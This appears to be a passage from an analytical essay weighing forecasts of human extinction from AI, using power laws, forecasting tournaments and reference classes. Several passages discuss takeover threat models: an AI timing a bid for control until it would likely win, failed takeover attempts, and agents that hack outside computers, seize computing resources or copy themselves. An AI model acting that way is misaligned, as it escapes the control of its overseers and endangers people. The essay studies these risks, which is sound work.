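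The same calculation is much less informative for a recent technology. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and it would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving that long even if the yearly extinction risk had been 1 in 35. For a technology that has existed for ten years, a yearly risk of about 1 in 5 would give the same chance of survival.

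## Whether smaller AI disasters must be likelier than total ones

AI is too recent for humanity's survival so far to reveal much about its dangers, but extinction forecasts can still be checked by what they imply about smaller disasters. In past wars and plagues, small death tolls were far more common than large ones. If the same is true of AI, a 10% or higher chance of extinction implies a chance of smaller disasters too high for almost anyone to accept.

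### From 6 percent to 239 percent

Vasco Grilo put this argument to a donor who had given a 30 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. His calculation has three steps:

1. The donor also gave roughly a 20 percent chance of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, within ten years. If extinction would follow soon afterwards, the chance of extinction within ten years is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percent.
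2. Power laws fitted to battle deaths per war have an average tail exponent of 1.6. At that exponent, a loss ten times as large is 10^(−1.6) = 0.025 times as likely.
3. Killing everyone is ten times as large a loss as killing a tenth of humanity. The chance of losing at least a tenth within ten years is therefore 0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39, or 239 percent.

No probability can exceed 100 percent, so something in the calculation must be wrong. Grilo thought the mistake was the 6 percent figure. He puts the probability of human extinction in the next ten years below one in a million.

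A heavier tail would help the donor only a little. Since the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity cannot exceed 1, the chance of extinction cannot exceed 10^(−α). This limit is 2.5 percent at α = 1.6, 10 percent at α = 1, and 24 percent at α = 0.62, Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate for epidemics. Someone who uses α = 1 and gives extinction a 10 percent chance must be certain that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity.

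Part of the argument holds for any curve. Losing at least a tenth of the population can't be less likely than extinction, because extinction is itself such a loss. The donor first put the chance of AI killing 10 percent of the population at about one in a thousand. Grilo explained that he had meant 10 percent or more, so the donor's answer had to be slightly above 6 percent.

A forecaster can consistently give 6 percent to extinction and 6.1 percent to any loss of a tenth or more of humanity. The 239 percent figure arises only if deaths from AI follow the curve for battle deaths. Grilo's argument depends on that assumption, but he has agreed elsewhere that AI as a whole does not belong in the same category as familiar causes of death.

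### Why the outcomes might divide in two

The donor replied that superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or nobody. He thought power laws often fit a mixture of many kinds of events, such as mass deaths from all causes, but saw no reason to expect a power law for deaths from superintelligent AI.

The case for two outcomes is strongest for an AI that seeks lasting control. If it tries too early, people switch it off and few of them die. If it succeeds, nobody is left who could stop it after the first billion deaths, and any reason it had for killing those people may apply to the rest. A capable AI would also have reason to wait until it was likely to win. The chance of losing at least a share *x* of humanity is then roughly

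P(loss ≥ *x*) = *a* · *x*^(−α) + *t*.

The first term covers accidents and misuse, which may follow a falling curve as other disasters do. The second, *t*, is the chance that an AI takes control and kills everyone, and it is the same whether *x* is 10 percent or 100 percent. Data on small AI disasters could help estimate *a* and α but not *t*.

People who take AI takeover seriously disagree about how likely it is to kill many people but not everyone. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die as a by-product of rapid industrial growth. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone, though he warns that the subject is very speculative.

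One forecast from this debate gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of humanity and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and cases where a few survivors are kept in captivity. Under the curve for battle deaths, the forecast's 37 percent chance of losing at least 1 percent of humanity would imply only about a 0.02 percent chance of losing everyone. Nearly all of the difference comes from the view that superintelligence would probably kill either few people or almost everyone. That view alone does not make extinction likely, because someone could accept it and still put almost all the probability on few deaths.

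Forecasters on the website Metaculus have also treated AI as a special case. In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) used their predictions to compare partial and near-total losses this century.

| Cause | Loss of 10–95% of humanity | Loss of more than 95% | Near-total share of losses above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 9.2% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.7% | 0.9% | 9% |
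| AI | 2.4% | 7.2% | 75% |

These predictions are not fully consistent, because the forecasters gave a 4.2 percent chance of losing more than 95 percent of humanity from any cause, which is lower than their figure for AI alone. But they clearly did not expect AI catastrophes to become rarer with size the way wars do.

Grilo combined these figures with guesses about whether survivors would recover, and estimated a 2.84 percent chance of extinction from AI. He later fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes and got 0.004 percent for extinction from an AI malfunction by 2100, which is about 700 times lower. The second figure covers only malfunctions, but much of the gap probably arises because the second method starts with small catastrophes and assumes that larger ones are less likely.

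The donor objected that even slight doubt about the curve would raise such a low estimate substantially. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the 0.004 percent figure, and otherwise accepts the donor's 30 percent, should have a combined estimate of about 0.3 percent. The objection is sound, though 0.3 percent is still far below 10 percent.

### Whether failed attempts should come first

Sceptics can accept that a takeover would either fail or succeed, and still ask why nobody has seen the failures. If every attempt has the same chance *s* of success and attempts continue until one works, the average number of failures before the first success is

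(1 − *s*) / *s*.

At *s* = 10 percent, nine attempts fail on average before one succeeds. At 50 percent, one does, and at 90 percent, usually none do. So unless the first serious attempt is likely to succeed, some failures should come first, and a few of them might kill many people. Each failure would also give governments and companies a reason to improve their defences, which would lower the chance that later attempts succeed.

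The usual answer is that an AI able to take over would also be able to judge when to try. That is plausible for a single system far more capable than people, but less so if many companies release systems of varying ability over several years, because some would probably misjudge their chances. A war between people and AI could also stop partway, after hundreds of millions of deaths, which would be an outcome between a small disaster and extinction.

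*The curve of AI death*, a forum post, argues that AI deaths should follow some kind of power law because deaths from plagues and human conflicts do. It allows for a "spikier" curve, since events may happen faster, but questions whether anyone knows enough to predict a few deaths in self-driving cars and then, a few years later, 8 billion deaths at once. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain of that sequence. It is a weaker reason to expect a power law, because people who expect sudden extinction reject the comparison with plagues and wars.

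The post suggests setting up prediction markets on smaller AI death tolls, since nobody can collect winnings on a bet that everyone will die. Some forecasts of smaller disasters already exist. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that various causes would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The combined estimate was 10 percent for AI, compared with 23 percent for war and 22 percent for natural pandemics. Individual estimates for AI ranged from 1 to 40 percent, partly because at least one forecaster counted wars fought with AI.

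Extinction would also be a death toll above one million, so anyone who accepts the group's 10 percent forecast cannot give extinction by AI a probability above 10 percent over the same decade. Evan Hubinger's estimate of above 10 percent within a decade is therefore incompatible with the forecast, even if every AI disaster that killed a million people went on to kill everyone. The conflict is far greater if larger death tolls are less likely. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths, so at α = 1 the forecast would imply about a 1 in 80,000 chance of extinction.

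Forecasts of still smaller disasters are less useful for this purpose. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* shows a 75 percent chance of an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A software failure could meet that condition without killing anyone, so the forecast is not an estimate of how often AI will kill people.

### Extinction as a share of catastrophe

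The 2022 tournament asked separately about catastrophe and extinction. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes that forecasters expected to end in extinction. The table uses the medians Hadshar reports for 2100, which are the superforecasters' except in the last row. The exponent is the value of α at which a power law would give the same share.

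| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 2.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% | 1.1 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.7 |
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 0.6 |

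The superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons are close to the curve for battle deaths, but their figures for AI are not. Applying an exponent of 1.6 to their 2.13 percent for an AI catastrophe would give about 0.05 percent for extinction, a seventh of their actual estimate. So even forecasters with low estimates do not seem to apply the historical curve for war to AI. The superforecasters differ from the AI experts mainly in thinking an AI catastrophe of any size much less likely.

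The share of AI catastrophes that would be total also depends on the date. The superforecasters' medians imply a share of 1 percent for catastrophes by 2030, 4 percent by 2050 and 18 percent by 2100. For the AI experts, the shares are 6, 22 and 25 percent. Both groups apparently expected early AI disasters to leave more survivors than later ones. This fits the sceptics' view that partial disasters should come first, but it also implies that early disasters could be a poor guide to later ones.

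The ratio of two medians can mislead, because the medians may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2 and 20 percent, and the chance of extinction at 0.5, 0.01 and 0.4 percent respectively. The medians are 2 and 0.4 percent, so extinction appears to make up 20 percent of the catastrophe risk. But the forecasters' own shares are 50, 0.5 and 2 percent, with a median of 2 percent. The tournament's forecasts varied a great deal. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) reports that 7 of 163 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

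The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament that not everyone answered. The share for AI also falls to about 5 percent among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. Their medians were 1.82 percent for catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction. The 5 percent share is still more than twice the share for nuclear weapons among all superforecasters. The table is therefore more reliable as evidence that forecasters treat AI differently from war and disease than as a measure of the difference.

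### Killing more than 60 percent of humanity

Sceptics emphasise how hard it would be to reach the last survivors, but the two sides also disagree about disasters that fall short of extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in 2023 how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median answer was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics.

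For existential catastrophe, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. That gap is about five times as large as the gap for a loss of 60 percent. The difference is real, but most of the disagreement is already present for a 60 percent loss, which could leave more than 3 billion people alive.

The groups also differ over what would happen after a very large loss. In another survey from the same project, the sceptics put the chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than half of humanity without causing extinction at 1 percent, and the chance of extinction by any of three AI-related routes at about 0.05 percent. The concerned group put these chances at 5 percent and about 15 percent. So the sceptics considered the partial loss about 20 times as likely as extinction, while the concerned group considered extinction about three times as likely as the partial loss.

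Under a power law with an exponent of 1.6, a third of all losses above one half would be total. The sceptics' answers imply a smaller share, about 5 percent, and the concerned group's a larger one, about 75 percent. The sceptics' answers are hard to reconcile with the 18 percent from the tournament, although most of the sceptics were superforecasters who had taken part in it. Adding medians for separate outcomes is imprecise, and eleven sceptics are too few to show what most superforecasters believe.

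### Incidents that kill nobody

Both sides can claim support from incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes but kill nobody, such as an agent breaking into outside computers. Sceptics can point out that people noticed and stopped the system, as they expect to happen with other dangerous behaviour. People who expect AI systems' attempts to gain control either to fail with little harm or to kill everyone can answer that a death toll of zero is what a failed attempt would produce, so it isn't reassuring. The number of deaths therefore hardly helps to decide between these readings. Better evidence would be how often such systems try to gain control, how close they come, and whether people find out in time.

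In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues similarly asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it had sought power in one of several ways. These included hacking, taking over computing resources and trying to copy itself. The event didn't have to involve any deaths. The concerned group's median probability was 30 percent and the sceptics' was 5 percent.

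The participants also said how the answer would change their estimates of existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 30 percent if such an incident happened and 18 percent if it did not, while the sceptics' medians were 0.20 percent and 0.12 percent. Both groups' estimates would be about 1.7 times as high with such an incident as without one, so it would not bring them closer to agreement. Participants spent only about ten minutes on these forecasts.

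The sceptics would respond more strongly to a series of disasters. Another question asked about an AI event that killed at least 10,000 people or did at least $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by one at least ten times as large. The sceptics gave this a 0.25 percent chance by 2030, but said such disasters would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The concerned group's median estimate was lower if the disasters happened (17 percent) than if they did not (23 percent), perhaps because some of them expected disasters to prompt stricter controls. In an earlier, quicker round of forecasts, the same disasters had raised the group's median to 37 percent. Damage alone could also satisfy this question, so two costly cyberattacks with no deaths could count as escalating disasters without providing any evidence about the curve of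 AI death tolls.

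## How to weigh rival comparisons and the people who make them

Someone who compares AI with past wars and plagues puts the chance of human extinction near zero, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among mammoths and giant kangaroos can put it above half. They disagree about how much each comparison should count and whose judgement to trust. Better data on past deaths would not settle this disagreement, because they mostly accept the same data.

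### The charge that each side picks its own comparison

The outside view has a good reputation in ordinary forecasting. Freitas-Groff quotes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), who wrote that "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than reasoning from the details of a case, if people apply both methods with equal skill. He also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, who report that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. Base rates often feel wrong to the person using them, so a feeling that AI is different isn't enough reason to drop them.

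Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised one use of this reasoning in the post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. As Freitas-Groff summarises it, much of the post is about people who name a reference class to end a discussion. If someone explains why the present case differs, these people can reply that base rates work even when they seem wrong, so no argument about AI itself could change their minds.

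A related complaint is that the method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers with the class that suits it. In Scott Alexander's exchange with an imagined opponent, for example, the same rule gives about 1 percent based on past inventions and 93 percent based on extinct human-like species. If people choose the class after settling on an answer, it adds no support for that answer.

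Freitas-Groff replies that base rates should be the starting point, and that arguments about AI should then raise or lower the odds. He concedes that people can keep proposing reference classes indefinitely, but says that some are more plausible than others and that the spread of results still suggests a reasonable range. Listing the classes also shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

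This is a good answer to anyone who calls base rates useless, but the range depends on who draws up the list. Freitas-Groff's list includes recalls of cars, drugs and meat. Someone who added fifty more consumer products could change a simple average greatly, so the weight given to each class matters as much as the choice of classes.

### Freitas-Groff's combined estimate

Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, reduces them for classes that largely repeat one another, and sometimes gives more weight to a class he finds especially convincing. He gives the most weight to the arrival of more intelligent species, less to other alleged extinction threats such as asteroids and biological weapons, and far less to everything else. The table gives his averages for extinction within 50 years.

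| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Deaths from existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The average of 0.14 percent listed for the class of existing AI systems must be a mistake, because the highest estimate in that class is 0.10 percent. The error hardly affects the total, which he summarises as a mean of about 0.03 to 4 percent for extinction by 2070. Depending on how he combines and interprets the classes, his results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

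The two ends of the 0.03 to 4 percent range come from two ways of averaging. An arithmetic mean averages the probabilities directly. His geometric mean averages the logarithms of the odds, so a tiny estimate pulls it down much further. With equal weights, 6.7 percent and 0.005 percent have an arithmetic mean of 3.4 percent and a geometric mean of 0.2 percent.

When comparisons conflict, it is usually better to average the probabilities themselves, as Ryan Greenblatt argued about Vasco Grilo's curves for war, because one comparison may be right and another irrelevant, and nobody knows which. A geometric mean makes sense when several people have tried to measure the same thing and each has made some error. The 4 percent figure is therefore the better summary of Freitas-Groff's classes, and it makes double-digit estimates much easier to justify than 0.03 percent does. Moving from 4 to 10 percent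 requires evidence that favours extinction by 2.7 to 1, while moving from 0.03 to 10 percent requires 370 to 1.

Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's resources AI would control, and got means of 16 to 26 percent. These are shares of resources, not probabilities of a takeover. They combine quantities as different as the share of land that humans use, the assets of governments and companies, the share of the economy that AI could automate, and the chance that a major invention transforms society. They are also rougher than they look, since his average for AI's share of the economy (30.5 percent) is below the lowest estimate that should have gone into it (34.3 percent).

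Even so, the contrast with his extinction figures is useful. He concludes that the risk of existential catastrophe, if it includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two ranges. The AI Impacts survey asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so a machine-learning researcher who answered 10 percent could defend that answer from these reference classes alone. An estimate of 10 percent for extinction alone is higher than both of his means.

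### How much the species comparison has to count

A simpler calculation includes only the two comparisons that people argue about most. Suppose that the history of human death tolls implies practically no chance of extinction, the history of species implies a chance *p*, and a person puts a weight *w* on the species comparison. Then

P(extinction) = *w* · *p* + (1 − *w*) · 0 = *w* · *p*.

The next table uses Freitas-Groff's 50-year average and several of the animal loss rates behind it.

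| Source of *p* | *p* | Total if *w* is 10% | Total if *w* is 50% | Weight needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His 50-year average | 6.69% | 0.7% | 3.3% | no weight is enough |
| All mammal species | 16% | 1.6% | 8% | 63% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 3.4% | 17% | 29% |
| Species of very large animals | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Genera of very large animals | 67% | 6.7% | 34% | 15% |

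Someone who thinks wars and plagues are by far the better comparison, and gives them a weight of 85 percent, can still hold a double-digit estimate. Critics therefore can't refute such an estimate just by arguing that death tolls are more relevant than species extinctions. But someone who relies entirely on the species comparison, and averages it as Freitas-Groff does, gets at most 6.69 percent. So the choice of species matters at least as much as the choice between species extinctions and death tolls.

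The larger values of *p* don't account for time. Very large animals died out over thousands of years, after humans had already reached them. For AI to cause human extinction this century, a sufficiently capable AI must also exist and act quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives some figures for the first condition, drawn from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

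The panel counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039.

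Someone who accepts these dates needs to put a weight of 19 percent, rather than 15, on the 67 percent figure to reach 10 percent by 2100, even if AI kills as soon as it can. To reach 10 percent by 2039, when the chance that such AI exists is only about 20 percent, they need a weight of 75 percent. Evan Hubinger's estimate covers an even shorter period. Someone who shares it can avoid needing such a high weight by expecting dangerous AI much sooner than the panel does, but then the estimate depends mostly on that expectation.

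The same survey asked how large AI's impact would be in 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 10 a chance of 11 percent and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Multiplying these chances by the 67 percent loss rate would give extinction probabilities of 7.4 and 5.7 percent. But the panel's median expert gives only a 2 percent chance that AI will kill even a tenth of humanity by 2050. A very beneficial AI could also reach level 10, and most panelists evidently think that AI could change the world as much as humans did without wiping out humans as humans wiped out mammoths.

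To hold a double-digit estimate for extinction this century, then, someone must either give substantial weight to the fate of large animals and expect a similar process to run far faster, or have direct evidence about AI. Someone who uses both risks counting the same reason twice. The theory that intelligent agents tend to seek resources is a main reason to take the species comparison seriously, so a person who has used it to justify giving that comparison a weight of 50 percent can't use it again to raise the result. Evidence specific to AI systems, such as how reliably developers can detect hidden aims, doesn't have this problem.

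### The objection that no comparison works

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject every weight in the last table. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with past cases, theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases vary in how useful they are for forecasting. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent with a different set of past accidents, which is good enough for business. Political events are harder to forecast this way, though Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had never happened, could be compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent. They mention animal extinctions,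 the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and say that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can be used to estimate the risk from asteroids, they say, because the physics is known and thousands of small impacts indicate how often to expect a large one. Nothing similar exists for technology and government, so estimates there depend on judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less, and the lowest quarter gave almost zero.

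The objection is strong for the two questions that Narayanan and Kapoor name, whether superintelligent AI will exist and whether people will control it. It is weaker for what would happen afterwards. Past epidemics give some evidence about whether people in remote places would survive, and animal extinctions give some about what happens to a species that loses the land it needs. But a full estimate has to multiply the probabilities of all these steps, so it can't be more reliable than the least reliable of them.

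Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, like the complaint by Amanda Shendruk, who cites them, counts equally against confident low numbers. Yet they discuss at length why forecasts might be too high, and set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. They suspect that people who believe in AI's power are more likely to become AI researchers, that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among people in AI safety, and that worry about existential risk attracts people to forecasting. They defend the imbalance by arguing that anyone who wants governments to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers behind the request.

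That is a reasonable rule for deciding when a government may act, but it doesn't make a low probability more accurate than a high one. A reader replied to the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and asked how its authors could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They had promised to defend that claim in a later essay.

The two reposted their argument in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they consider the newer estimates no more rigorous than the earlier ones. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. A sceptic who argues from death tolls can't easily use their argument, because it would also rule out the sceptic's own base rate.

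### Whether forecasting skill carries over

If the comparisons can't settle the matter, people might defer to whoever has predicted best. Tetlock's method is to forecast something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

Narayanan and Kapoor think past accuracy can't help either. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the better forecaster's average advantage is then only about ε². Luck alone shifts an average over *N* questions by about

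√(0.1/*N*),

so the advantage becomes visible only when *N* is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million questions. With the Brier score, which measures squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

These numbers are so large because almost every question in the example is about an ordinary event. A large exaggeration is much easier to catch when all the questions are about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance of that. People could therefore learn whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general, but they couldn't be sure that the lesson applied to AI.

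The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 7 to 20 percent to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts 21 to 44 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had assigned 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Across all four questions, superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

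These results favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1 if we treat them as a single test of who better understood the pace of AI. It would be a mistake to multiply the ratios for the four questions, which would give about 65 to 1, because the same general progress in AI drove all four results.

On other subjects, experts sometimes did worse than superforecasters. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, but the experts' median forecasts for the cost of clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from air were further off. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the check doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that superforecasters deserve more credit than experts if anyone gives such forecasts any credit.

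Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This result only partly supports arguments from base rates. Assuming no change works well on most questions and would rule out extinction, but it fails badly when the world does change.

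Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had no clear relationship to how worried they were about long-term risk, with correlations close to zero. Superforecasters' success at predicting elections and wars is still a reason to listen to them, but these results are not a reason to prefer their 0.38 percent estimate for extinction by AI to the experts' 3 percent.

### The newest forecasts

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI's abilities. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, those on the panel raised their average rating of AI's impact in 2040 by 0.39 levels on Silver's scale, about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AGI in 2047 if it arrives this century, three years earlier than the experts do. Their median date for an AI with an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours is 2028, two years before the experts'.

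Superforecasters also expect serious harm from AI. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median expert said 62 percent. Harm on that scale is far short of extinction, so we can't tell from these answers whether superforecasters have also raised their estimates of extinction.

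The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel gives a 5 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. It also reports a median forecast of 12.3 percent from four leading AI models. The tournament's AI experts put extinction at about a quarter of their figure for catastrophe. As a rough guide, that ratio would imply about a 1 percent chance of extinction from the panel's forecast and about 3 percent from the AI models' forecast.

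AI models now match superforecasters on the Institute's standard forecasting test. But Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions. Human extinction is among the least traditional. The models were presumably also trained on the published estimates, so their agreement or disagreement with people is weak evidence.

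### When AI arrives and what it does

A forecaster can be badly wrong about how soon AI becomes powerful and roughly right about how dangerous it would be. For extinction that requires highly capable AI,

P(extinction by 2100) = P(capable AI in time) × P(extinction by 2100, given capable AI in time).

The mistakes about mathematics and reading tests bear mainly on the first factor. That factor can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how much correcting it can raise an estimate. In the survey after the tournament, which Hadshar reports, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The question with that assumption did not name AI as the cause. The assumption reduced the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement is about what such AI would do.

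The median forecasts for extinction by 2200 were still below 10 percent, at 3 percent for superforecasters and 7 percent for AI experts. Under a different assumption, that AI would raise world output more than 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year, the experts' medians were slightly lower, at 3 percent by 2100 and 5 percent by 2200.

The two factors are partly linked, however. If AI arrives sooner, governments and developers have less time to prepare, which is why both optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel thought faster progress would be more dangerous. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, four decades before the deadline in the tournament's survey. A fivefold increase would raise the superforecasters' 1 percent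 to 5 percent and the AI experts' 6 percent to 30 percent. That adjustment is probably too large, because part of the fivefold difference comes from the greater chance that highly capable AI will exist at all.

Expecting the world to change slowly could also have caused errors in both factors. It would have led superforecasters to underestimate the test results, and it might have led them to assume that people would notice a dangerous AI in time to stop it. The sceptics in the 2023 project are a useful check on this explanation, because they expected highly capable AI this century and still thought existential catastrophe very unlikely. Their confidence may instead have come from expecting its consequences to unfold slowly.

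The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, superforecasters will have made another large mistake about timing, but that will be little evidence about whether anyone could survive an AI that tried to kill them.
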